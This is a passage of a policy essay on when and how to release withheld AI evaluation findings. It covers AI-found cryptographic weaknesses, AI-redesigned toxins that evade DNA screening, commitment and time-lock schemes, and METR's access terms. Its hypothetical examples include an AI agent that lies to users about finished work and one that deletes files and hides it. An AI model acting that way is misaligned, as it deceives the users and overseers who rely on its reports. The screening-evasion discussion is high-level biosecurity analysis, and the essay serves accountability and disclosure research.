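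Neither company gave a date for releasing any of the withheld material or named an event that would lead to its release. By the definitions used so far, this is burial, although both may well intend to publish eventually.

Anthropic handled another cryptographic discovery very differently that autumn. Its models had found a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new post-quantum standards. On 16 November it shared the results with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a body of 21 cryptographers that advises on how to disclose a break. Anthropic published the results two weeks later. CIRG released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day, concluding that the attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than older attacks on the same standards. The case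 shows that independent experts can assess difficult mathematics within two weeks, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic could have treated the other findings the same way, because publishing a result like this one is easy to defend.

### The government's part in the timing

The US government had known about the withheld findings for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the private talks back to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They hadn't broken any encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

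The NSA asked the companies to pause. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, all three did. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November.

The public learned of the companies' discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA cited them in urging operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement the same day that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat." Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when." But VandeHei writes that the NSA's warning came sooner than the companies had expected, so the agency seems to have made the final decision on timing.

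Reuters's sources say the NSA is considering a rule that would let it see any significant AI code-breaking result first, and another that would require security clearances for sensitive work. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when."

Letting the NSA decide when to release findings about encryption is awkward because the agency both protects American networks and breaks foreign codes, and a weakness is more useful to a code-breaker while it stays secret. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. Only people with access to classified information can answer. Nothing public suggests that the agency is delaying release to exploit them, and it did warn people early. But without a release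 date, outsiders can't expect an explanation by any particular time.

### What outsiders worked out anyway

The official notices gave outsiders enough clues to start guessing. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collects some of the results. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also reasoned that the attack must work on ordinary computers, since a quantum attack would be an urgent threat only if someone had made great progress in building quantum computers, and nobody had mentioned any. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote that a reliable source had told him that one of these curves, P-256, was broken, as Soghoian reports. (Cryptographers call a method broken if an attack beats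 the expected difficulty, even when nobody could carry out the attack in practice.)

Both may be wrong. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance doesn't describe the listed algorithms as weakened, and that none of them had approval for those networks in the first place.

Defenders got conflicting advice about RSA. Valsorda thought it might be fine as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had received a briefing and that people should assume RSA was affected too. An engineer who can replace only one system this year needs to know which of them is right. Soghoian fears that people who can't tell will rush every upgrade at once, which is expensive and can take important systems offline.

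The vagueness caused other problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings in which Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, plunged, and a US official felt the need to tell people that they didn't have to hoard food. A full account would probably have caused some of that alarm too, but the partial one gave attackers a plausible place to look without showing defenders what to replace.

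### Applying the two versions of the promise

A promise to release the findings after a fixed delay is hard to apply because the companies won't say when they made the discoveries. If they reported them to the government on 1 August 2026, a 90-day window would have ended on 30 October, a month before the public heard anything, and a one-year delay would end on 1 August 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would be ready by then, since they plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, but most of the world probably wouldn't be. Under an executive order from June 2026, US agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to convert the rest.

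If the attack is practical, publishing it in August 2027 could expose banks, hospitals and governments even if they had acted at a normal speed. If the attack needs more computing power than anyone has, publishing it might do little harm. Outsiders don't know which is true, so they can't judge whether a one-year delay is too short or longer than necessary.

A known release date for an attack might make people migrate faster, because it would be harder to ignore than another advisory. Project Zero's deadlines are supposed to work this way, but they pressure one vendor at a time. A release date here would pressure millions of organisations, many of which depend on suppliers that haven't finished their own upgrades. Some equipment can't be upgraded at all. NSA (2026) warns that the algorithms devices use to check their built-in software may be impossible to change after purchase.

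Releasing findings only after mitigation would let them stay secret until the slowest users have adopted it, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can do much to hurry those users.

### Could finished migration be the trigger?

Completed migration to the new standards would be hard to use as a trigger for release because nobody could say when it was complete, even though it would remove the weak mathematics from use. Old devices will keep running in factories and cars for decades, and Bitcoin whose owners have lost their keys can't be moved to a safer address, so a trigger that required every system to change would never be met.

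Migration also can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted. According to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. If a spy recorded a hospital's traffic in 2026 and the attack becomes public in 2036, the spy can read the 2026 records even if the hospital has since replaced its encryption.

How long a flaw in cryptography stays dangerous depends on what the cryptography is used for. A *digital signature* proves who wrote a message or a piece of software. A forged signature works only on a device that still accepts the old method, so the danger mostly ends when devices stop accepting it. With encryption, the danger lasts until the intercepted messages no longer matter. A company's sales figures may be out of date within two years, while a medical record can stay sensitive for the patient's lifetime.

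A better trigger would be the date on which NIST withdraws approval for the affected algorithms, which is publicly known in advance and outside the AI companies' control. NIST (2026) has said that it and other cryptographers urgently need to reconsider their projections, and according to Soghoian it plans to publish a faster timetable soon. NIST could still postpone the date, and would be under pressure to do so if many agencies were late. The date should therefore prompt a decision about whether to publish the method, with a separate judgment about intercepted messages. The names of the affected algorithms don't need to wait until then, because people need to know what to replace.

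### Goldwasser's argument against slowing research

The NSA's pause raises the possibility of avoiding these dilemmas by not looking for such weaknesses. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against this. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the theory of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

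She accepts secrecy about results and considers responsible disclosure essential, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and put defences in place. But she distinguishes caution about publishing from slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research gives them less reason to trust it. And no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. If American researchers stop, others may find the same weakness and tell nobody.

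VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption sooner. This is an argument for pausing the research, since a result that nobody has found can't be stolen. The risk of theft is a good reason to guard the research closely, and perhaps to limit how many people work on it. But it supports a full pause only if theft is more likely than independent discovery, and two companies have just made such discoveries separately within months of each other.

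Goldwasser's point about containment is also an argument against very long secrecy. If rivals will eventually find the weakness, withholding it does little more than allow time to migrate, and that time becomes less useful each year. She doesn't say how long the secrecy should last. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in defence of their research, but her argument doesn't support withholding the findings indefinitely.

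Publication rules are also ineffective when a company pauses testing, because a deadline can only force the release of findings that exist. One company stopped running tests in October, which left no results from them to release, and the public didn't learn of the pause until weeks later.

### AI-redesigned toxins and DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch customers who request the genes for dangerous proteins. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, reported that AI could defeat this check. They used protein-design software to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, including toxins, and the screening programs missed many of them. The team worked entirely on computers and made none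 of the altered proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

The researchers treated the problem like a software flaw. After starting work in late 2023, they privately warned the makers of the screening programs and helped them improve the software. They posted an account of the process in December 2024, ten months before the article in Science. Even the improved programs missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work.

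The team could fix most of the problem but not all of it, so the full data would still help someone looking for designs that pass screening. The researchers published the conclusion and much of the evidence, and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Other scientists can apply for access, which is harder to get for more dangerous material. IBBIS checks who they are and what they want the material for, and approved users sign an agreement that includes nondisclosure terms.

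The arrangement provides for later release. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and one of the researchers, wrote when the article came out that the material can be declassified "when risks subside," and that another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS can't continue. The second provision matters because any organisation that holds records for a long time may close. But Horvitz gave no date and no test for whether the risks have subsided. This is release after mitigation with no fallback date, so the data could stay restricted forever without anyone breaking a promise.

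This arrangement is still much better than what happened with the cryptography findings, because sceptical scientists can apply to see the data and check the conclusion, and screening companies know what to improve.

### Bird flu and botulinum

Biologists argued about similar cases before AI was involved. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, made versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. That December a US government advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The plan depended on giving those details privately to scientists and health officials who needed them, but the government never found a workable way to do that. Experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured full publication. In March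 2012 the advisory board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in full by the end of June.

No known attack has used the papers, but such attacks are so rare that this is only weak evidence that publication was safe. The dispute is more useful as a warning about redaction. If an evaluator withholds the details of a finding but cannot share them with the people who need them, the pressure to publish everything will grow.

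In 2013 researchers at California's health department reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, and that existing antitoxins didn't work well against it. They published the discovery but withheld the genetic sequence until a treatment was available. A sequence was public by the end of 2014, little more than a year later, and in 2015 a study by US government scientists found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. The danger was smaller than it first seemed, but other laboratories could not easily discover this without the sequence. Reviewers of a withheld finding should therefore recheck whether the original alarm was justified, as well as whether a fix has arrived.

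### Four rules for findings without a fix

An exception rule has to handle both honest and dishonest claims that no fix exists. The table applies four possible rules to two cases. The first is the attack on encryption, assuming it is practical. The second is a hypothetical finding that a developer's AI agent often lies to users about finished work. The developer wants to hide this finding and claims that publishing it would be dangerous.

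| Rule | Attack on encryption | Agent that lies |
|---|---|---|
| No exception | Attackers get the method while many systems still depend on the old algorithms | The public gets the full result on time |
| Renewable extension | The method stays secret for as long as reviewers agree | The result stays secret if reviewers believe the developer |
| Conclusion only | The public learns which algorithms are weak, and the method stays secret | The public learns that the agent lies, but can't check how often |
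| Permanent secrecy with a notice | The public learns that some cryptography is weak | The public learns that a finding is missing |

**No exception** is the only one of the four options that fully prevents findings from being buried, but it is also the only one that requires evaluators to publish an attack they know still works. Its deterrent effect could also backfire, because if developers knew that every dangerous result would come out on a fixed date, some would refuse outside testers or stop running the tests most likely to find something. The rule is reasonable for harmful behaviour that users can guard against. If the finding is a method that could help someone make a weapon or break a bank's encryption, most evaluators would rightly refuse to publish it on the release date.

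A renewable extension prevents the harm of releasing a finding while it is still dangerous by letting someone withhold it for another fixed period, such as a year. Whether findings eventually become public depends on how often reviewers decide to release them. If reviewers released findings as rarely as US agencies lift patent secrecy orders, about 0.3% a year, half would still be secret after about 230 years. If they released a fifth of the remaining findings each year, half would be public in a little over three years. Since the same rule allows both outcomes, protection against indefinite secrecy depends mostly on who reviews the extension and what the developer has to prove.

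**Releasing only the conclusion** is a better answer to the dishonest claim. A developer hiding an embarrassing result mostly wants to hide the conclusion, which is usually the part that helps an attacker least. The ChatGPT leak is one exception, because a one-sentence announcement would have revealed the trick. Developers could also understate a conclusion that nobody can check, for example by writing that an agent "occasionally misreports progress" when it does so in 40% of trials. The IBBIS arrangement reduces that risk by letting qualified outsiders see the data. The first plan for the bird-flu papers failed partly because it had no such arrangement.

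**Permanent secrecy with a public notice** carries the least risk of harm from publication, but it does little to stop findings from being buried. A notice lets journalists and legislators ask questions. But they couldn't tell from "we are withholding a finding about biological misuse" whether the finding was a dangerous recipe or merely embarrassing. The companies have come close to following this rule with the cryptography findings so far, and the week of guessing shows that a vague notice can be harmful too. The case for permanent secrecy is strongest for details that stay dangerous, such as the weapon designs that the US government exempts from its usual release dates.

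The best rule combines two of these. The conclusion should come out on a fixed date that nobody can extend merely because no fix exists, so that the developer can't hide a bad result by saying it can't be fixed. If the full conclusion would reveal the method, a vaguer version should come out on that date and the full one later. The reproduction details can stay secret for a year at a time, as in the earlier pathogen example, while qualified outsiders have controlled access. Anyone who extends the secrecy should state what is still dangerous and what would have to change for release. An attacker may still learn something from the conclusion, and a lenient reviewer may keep renewing the secrecy of details that have become harmless.

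For the cryptography findings, a 90-day limit counted from the companies' statement would set a deadline of 5 March 2027 for naming the affected algorithms and saying how badly the findings weaken them. Naming them would give attackers some help, but experts have already publicly named a likely candidate. Keeping the name secret protects very little if they are right, and if they are wrong, engineers are hurrying to replace the wrong algorithm. The attack itself could stay secret much longer. Each year the reviewers would check how many systems still use the old algorithms, how much intercepted data remains sensitive, and whether anyone else has published the attack.

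## Proving that a withheld finding exists and will be released

If Anthropic and OpenAI did promise to name the weakened algorithms by 5 March 2027, outsiders would still have to trust them on several points. The public knows the findings exist only because the companies and the US government chose to announce them. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a report published in March was the one written months earlier or a milder version. And if the companies published nothing in March, nobody else could publish the findings.

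A developer can publish a notice that it is withholding a finding. If it also publishes a code computed from the text, it can later prove that nobody has rewritten the text. To make sure the text comes out, someone other than the developer needs to hold it or the means of reading it.

### Project Zero's public notices

In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor, a practice it calls Reporting Transparency. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but doesn't describe the flaw. For example, Project Zero's register shows that the team told Apple about a flaw in "macOS Frameworks" on 30 October 2026 and that the 90-day deadline expires on 28 January 2027.

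On 3 November 2026 the register listed 44 open reports, 33 of them about Apple's software. When a vendor fixes a flaw or declines to, the entry moves to a second table, which gives the number of days a fix took. If the deadline passes without a fix, the entry moves to a third table. The team updates the page about once a week, so anyone who saves copies of it can see whether an entry has disappeared.

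Willis explains that the notice is meant to tell phone makers that a fix should be coming, since a chip maker may fix a flaw in its own code long before the phone makers that use the code pass the fix on to their customers. AI has similar supply chains, since many companies build products on another company's model and would want to know that an evaluator has reported something about it. The notice was not meant to stop findings from being buried, but a public date also puts pressure on whoever set it, because people will notice if nothing appears.

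One objection is that the notice tells attackers where to look. Project Zero replies that all complex software has flaws, so hearing that someone has reported one in Android's media server isn't "materially useful" to an attacker. Willis adds that the team withholds any information it believes would materially help someone find the flaw.

This reply is convincing for a product as large as macOS but less so for a small open-source project. Suppose a project makes 40 changes to its public code in three months, and 25 of them clearly concern documentation or packaging. An attacker who knows that a fix is due within that time has only 15 changes to examine, and might find the fix before users have installed it. The reply also dates from when searching a product for flaws took more skilled labour. AI has since sped up that search, as Silvanovich notes, so a hint about where to look is more useful.

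The risk of announcing a withheld AI finding depends on how much the notice reveals. Most people already assume that any model has jailbreaks, so they learn little from an announcement of one more. Announcing that a named model has an unfixed problem involving nerve agents is riskier, which is why the notice in the earlier pathogen timetable left out the model's name.

Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, also objects that a notice that doesn't say how severe a flaw is could cause needless panic, and that Google is not neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. The register partly answers the charge of bias, since it covers Google's products too. Of the six flaws in the overdue table on 3 November, five were in Android or Google's Pixel phones. Panic is harder to prevent, because a severity rating that reassured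 people about minor flaws would also show attackers which of Apple's 33 flaws to look for first.

### How a hash commitment works

A developer could give notice of a finding in March and publish a softened version in September, because the notice doesn't lock in the finding's content. A *hash commitment* prevents this without revealing the text.

A developer can prove that it wrote up a finding before releasing it by using a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, but changing even a comma gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the code to the text, or to find two texts that share a code. Suppose the developer publishes the code in March and keeps the text secret until September. Anyone can then put the published text through the same function and confirm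 that it is the original by checking that the result matches the code from March.

The method fails if the text is easy to guess. Suppose the whole finding is "threshold crossed: yes". A reader can't reverse the code, but can put both possible answers through the function and see which one produces that code. The codes below are invented and shortened.

| Text | Code |
|---|---|
| threshold crossed: yes | 7be2… |
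| threshold crossed: no | c09d… |
| threshold crossed: yes, followed by a secret 39-digit number | 1fa6… |

If the developer publishes the hash 7be2…, it reveals the result, because anyone can hash each possible result and see which one matches. A longer report can be guessed in the same way if it follows a standard form. A form with ten yes-or-no answers and a success rate in whole percentages has only 103,424 possible versions, and a laptop could hash them all within seconds.

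The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the text before computing the code. To confirm a guess of "yes", a reader would then have to guess the number too. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every 39-digit number would take more than ten billion billion years. The developer later publishes the number with the text so that others can check the code. It can't switch to a different number then, because that would change the code.

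A dishonest developer could still publish two codes in March, one for "yes" and one for "no", and in September reveal only the text it prefers. Both codes would be genuine. Preventing this requires developers to account for every code they publish, including any they later say were mistakes.

### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic uses hash commitments for flaws its models find in other people's software. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic had published some of these commitments by 7 April 2026, when more than 99% of the flaws found by its Mythos model were still unpatched. It opened a public ledger in May, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November.

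Each entry has a code made with a standard hash function, SHA-3-512. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the hashed text includes the affected project, the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it, and how severe Anthropic and an outside security firm considered it. The public sees more of each entry over time.

| Stage | What the public sees |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the project's maintainers | The code and the date of commitment |
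| After it sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, the type of flaw and normally the full text behind the code |
| Withdrawn before release | The code and date, struck through |
| Withdrawn after release | The entry, with the date of withdrawal and the reason |

Anthropic's ledger shows a flaw's severity but hides the product, while Project Zero does the opposite. A notice that a serious flaw exists somewhere in open-source software gives an attacker almost no idea where to look, but users can't act on it either. This kind of notice suits an unreleased AI model, which has no customers to warn.

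To check an entry, a reader downloads the released text, runs it through SHA-3-512 and compares the result with the code in the ledger. If the outside firm has changed its severity rating since the commitment, the page shows the new rating next to the old one, so Anthropic can't make a serious flaw look as though it had always been rated minor.

Anthropic's list of hashed fields contains no secret random number. This hardly matters for a detailed report, because even an attacker who had found the same flaw would have to reproduce every word of the report to confirm the match. But a developer that copied the design for a one-line safety result would reveal the result, because others could hash likely wordings until one matched.

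An AI evaluator would also need to change how the ledger handles partial release. Anthropic computes one code from nearly the whole report, so a reader who has only the conclusion can't check it. The report includes a separate code for the demonstration attack, which lets Anthropic publish the report without the attack and prove later that the attack is the original. An evaluator could compute a separate code for every layer of a finding. In the pathogen case, the nonprofit would publish three codes on 8 March 2027, for the conclusion, the evidence and the reproduction details, each with its own random number. Readers could then check the conclusion on launch day while the rest stayed secret.

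The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than the codes. Anthropic says that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the code. A code proves that a text existed by a certain day only if someone else saw the code that day. Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger had received only two bulk updates in its first months and that its release dates didn't match the days the findings appeared there. An outside timestamp on each new code would take little effort and would prove that the code existed by that time.

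Garrity also counted 245 withdrawn entries, more than the 202 marked as fixed. Anthropic gives ordinary reasons for withdrawals: it retracts a finding, discovers that the flaw was already known, or edits the text, which creates a new code and a new entry. The old codes stay visible, so outsiders can count the withdrawals. But outsiders never see the text of an entry withdrawn before release, so Anthropic could also use withdrawal to hide a finding. If a retracted finding describes a flaw that isn't real, publishing the text endangers nobody, so it could be released. If an entry duplicates a report of a real flaw, its text could be released with that report.

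### Giving the text to someone else

A hash commitment doesn't oblige anyone to publish the text. If the developer loses the text or refuses to release it, the hash is useless.

The simplest safeguard is a custodian, such as a university, a law firm or a government institute, that holds a copy of the finding and agrees to publish it on a set date. IBBIS, which controls access to the AI-redesigned toxin data, already holds sensitive material for other researchers, though without a release date. A custodian can read the text to check that it matches the developer's description, and can delay publication if the danger hasn't passed. But it might leak the text, close down, or give in to legal threats from the developer.

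*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes how to depend less on any single custodian. The evaluator encrypts the text, publishes the result and divides the key among several custodians so that, for example, any three of five can reconstruct it. In that case, two dishonest custodians can't open the text early, and the text can still be released if two disappear.

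Dividing a key is easiest to see when any two custodians are enough. Suppose the key is 7. The evaluator chooses a random straight line that has a height of 7 at zero, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each custodian one point on it. One gets a height of 10 at x = 1, another 13 at x = 2, and another 16 at x = 3. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key. One alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can meet the axis at any height. To require three custodians, the evaluator uses a curve that takes three points to determine. (Real systems use very large numbers and a slightly different arithmetic.)

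If three of the five custodians refuse to cooperate, the text stays secret. The evaluator could require only two custodians to open it, but then two dishonest ones could open it early.

### Puzzles that take years to solve

Rivest and colleagues also proposed a method that needs no custodian. The evaluator locks the key inside a *time-lock puzzle*, a calculation that anyone can do but that takes a computer a long time.

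A small example of a time-lock puzzle starts with the number 2. Square it, divide by 253 and keep the remainder, then repeat with the result. Eight rounds give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36 and 31. To hide the key 100, the evaluator adds 31 and publishes 131. Anyone who completes the eight squarings can subtract 31 and recover the key. Each squaring needs the previous answer, so using a thousand computers is hardly faster than using one.

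The evaluator doesn't have to wait, because it made 253 by multiplying two primes, 11 and 23. Squaring 2 eight times gives 2 to the power of 256. Someone who knows the primes can replace the exponent 256 with 36, its remainder after dividing by 10 × 22 = 220, because 2 to the power of 36 leaves the same remainder, 31, when divided by 253. In a real puzzle, the number of squarings may be in the trillions and the primes are hundreds of digits long. The shortcut still takes very little time, and nobody else can use it without first working out the primes.

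The best-known time-lock puzzle, LCS35, was solved much earlier than planned. Rivest set it in 1999 to mark an anniversary of MIT's computer science laboratory, and meant it to last 35 years. It required roughly 80 trillion squarings. According to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019), Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it 15 years early. His software ran for three years and three months, according to Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019). A second team finished a few weeks later, after only two months on specialised chips.

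The second team was about 20 times as fast, so a puzzle that took a year on Fabrot's computer would have taken the specialised chips less than three weeks. This is a serious problem for a release date, because a well-funded attacker could secretly read the jailbreak long before the public.

A puzzle can also open too late, because the delay begins only when someone starts working on it. If nobody starts until five years after the evaluator publishes a ten-year puzzle, the text may stay locked for 15 years. Rivest and colleagues thought the method best suited to secrets lasting less than a month, and recommended custodians when the timing had to be exact.

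### Keys that a network releases on schedule

*tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) combines the fixed release date of a custodian with the automatic opening of a puzzle. It uses an existing network, the League of Entropy, whose members include companies, universities and foundations. At the time of the paper, the network had 23 computers and had run since 2020 without an outage.

Each member of the network holds only a share of a secret key. In the version that Gailly and colleagues describe, enough members combine their shares every 30 seconds to sign the number of the current round, and they publish the signature. That signature is also the key that decrypts anything encrypted to that round number. To seal a finding for 90 days, an evaluator encrypts it to the number of the round 259,200 rounds ahead. The evaluator doesn't need the network's help or permission to do this, and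 the members never learn that the finding exists.

When the round arrives, anyone with a copy of the encrypted text can read it, and even the person who encrypted it can't prevent this. The evaluator has to publish the encrypted text at the start, because otherwise it could delete the only copy. Gailly and colleagues list vulnerability reports as a use, and the network's developers offer a web app for encrypting them.

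drand's *Timelock Encryption*, a guide from the project that runs the software, lists several weaknesses. If enough members colluded, they could open everything early. If the network shut down, the members would delete their keys, and texts due for release after that would stay unreadable, at least until someone built a quantum computer able to break the encryption. A quantum computer could also open a text before its date. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding might create a similar risk sooner, since this scheme relies on elliptic curves and time-lock puzzles rely on the difficulty of factoring, and outsiders don't know how far the weaknesses extend.

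### A release that nobody can stop

The table compares the methods after an evaluator has published the encrypted text or, with a single custodian, given the custodian a copy. The evaluator could still publish the finding early under any of these methods.

| Method | If nobody acts on the release date | Who else could open it early | Who could prevent release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian | It stays secret | The custodian | The custodian |
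| Five custodians, three needed | It stays secret | Any three | Any three, by refusing |
| Time-lock puzzle | It stays secret until someone finishes the calculation | Anyone with much faster hardware | Nobody |
| Network of key holders | Anyone can read it | Enough members acting together | The members, by shutting down the network |

The network gives the strongest protection against burial because neither the developer nor the evaluator can cancel the release. For the same reason, it is the most dangerous way to store a finding that could still be used to cause harm. Suppose an evaluator seals a pathogen jailbreak for a year, expecting the developer to fix it, and the fix fails in the eleventh month. A custodian could wait another month, but the network would release the key on schedule. Its members couldn't delay one text without withholding the key to every other text due in the same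 round.

A release deadline that nobody can move is reasonable when the developer can make publication harmless by fixing the problem before then. If a finding has no fix, sealing the details for automatic public release would be reckless.

The evaluator could seal a finding's evidence and conclusion for automatic release, and leave the reproduction details with custodians who can refuse to publish them. If the full conclusion would reveal the method, the evaluator could seal a vaguer version instead.

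An evaluator can also guarantee that the details reach one chosen reader, such as a government testing institute, without automatically making them public. Gailly and colleagues point out that the evaluator can encrypt the text to that reader first and then seal the result with the time lock. On the chosen date, the network's key removes the outer layer, but only the reader can remove the inner one. The developer couldn't stop the institute from reading the details, and the institute could still decide not to publish them.

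### What outsiders still can't check

All these methods apply only to findings that someone has entered. In June 2026, Garrity noticed in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger left out a flaw Anthropic had already described in public. Anthropic's page listed it by November, and the omission may have been an oversight. But Garrity could spot it only because the flaw was already public, and nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed if a secret flaw had been left out.

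Anthropic's ledger covers findings that the company has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it is complete. By 2 November the company's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, about five times the number of ledger entries. Many of the rest may be false alarms, but Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they haven't yet had time to report.

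An entry can also be worthless. Rivest and colleagues warned that a sealed message "could be junk", because observers can't inspect it before it opens. They noted that proving something about a secret text without revealing it is possible in principle but difficult. For an AI finding, an easier method would be for an independent evaluator to read the text before it is sealed and sign a statement that the code matches a real result.

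A developer could also fill a register with trivial findings, publish them all on time and earn a reputation for openness while leaving out the serious ones. Even honest entries can be wrong. Garrity compared severity ratings for the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A hash commitment proves that Claude's rating hasn't changed, but it doesn't show whether the rating was right.

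And no register of findings can reveal a test that a developer chose not to run.

### Registering tests in advance

Evaluators can make missing findings easier to notice by publishing a numbered list of planned tests before they start, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. For each test, the final report must then give the result, cite an entry in the register of withheld findings, or explain why the test didn't happen.

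Suppose the nonprofit in the pathogen case registers a list of eight tests before its three weeks begin. Its report gives results for six, and the register shows that the nonprofit is withholding one. Readers can see from the list that test 5 is missing from a report that would otherwise have looked complete. They don't know what happened in that test, but they know to ask about it, and the nonprofit and the developer have to give an answer that someone may later contradict.

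The registration should also include the number of attempts the testers will make and the result that would count as dangerous. Otherwise, a developer could ask to change the threshold after seeing the score. If publishing the plan would reveal an unreleased model or a sensitive method, the nonprofit can publish only the number of tests and a code computed from the full plan and a secret random number, then release the plan at launch. Someone outside both organisations should timestamp the code to prove that the plan was written before the results came in.

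Registration works less well for tests that a developer runs on its own model. The developer can run tests privately first, then register only those the model passed. An outside evaluator has fewer chances to do this, because the developer's servers record when the evaluator first used the model.

Some of the most important findings are accidental. A tester checking an agent's coding skills might notice that it deletes files and lies about it, which no plan would have listed. An evaluator can promise to register such discoveries within a week, but outsiders would see no gap in the numbering if it didn't.

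## Who can delay, extend or enforce publication

In the pathogen case, a register would show that the nonprofit's conclusion is due on launch day, 6 April. Suppose the contract requires the company's consent to any publication, and the company's lawyers write on 5 April to refuse it. The nonprofit can then miss the date or break the contract. If it breaks the contract, it may face a lawsuit, and it probably won't see the next model before launch.

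### Why a bug finder can set a deadline alone

Project Zero can publish on its own schedule because it needs nothing from the vendor. Its researchers test products that anyone can buy or download, so a vendor can't stop the research by withdrawing access. The vendor wants the details of the flaw and time to fix it.

Researchers without Google's lawyers face more legal risk. Vendors have sometimes threatened them under anti-hacking laws, and American copyright law restricts breaking a product's technical protections. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about the rules for security research, notes that the US Copyright Office rejected an exemption for AI security research in 2024. Even so, a researcher who has signed no agreement restricting publication can choose a release date and accept the legal risk.

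An AI evaluator usually has to sign an agreement to get access, because only the developer has the model before launch. The evaluator may also want a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning or records of past incidents, and the developer can attach conditions to all of these.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the model's developer. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR needed nobody's permission to publish those three and could have chosen any date, but it had no inside information about how the companies use and monitor their models.

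METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it relies on them for access and for free use of their models. A company can withdraw both without giving a reason.

### METR's terms, from confidentiality to redaction

Some of METR's early work with developers was fully confidential. METR tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, and warns them that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal a secret. These precautions against leaks are sensible, but if a contract provides no way to publish a finding, staff who follow them will keep it secret forever. A release date would have made the biggest difference for the fully confidential work, because the public would eventually have learned that a test took place and what the results were.

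Later contracts allowed publication only with the company's approval. METR says it had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval. One was its August 2025 report on GPT-5, which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to clear. A release date would have replaced this veto with a right to comment. For example, OpenAI could have had 30 days to object, after which METR would have published even without its agreement.

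In the 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies no longer had a veto. METR sent them a draft a week before publication only to notify them. They could still redact or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Some "interesting pieces of color" were removed without any note in the report. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested.

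A release date would have restored the missing passages, perhaps a year later. It would have helped less with the pilot's other concession, which let any company withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined and left in the third week, the report would look the same as it does now. To make such withdrawals public, each company would have had to agree, when it joined, that METR would name every participant by a fixed date, including those that left.

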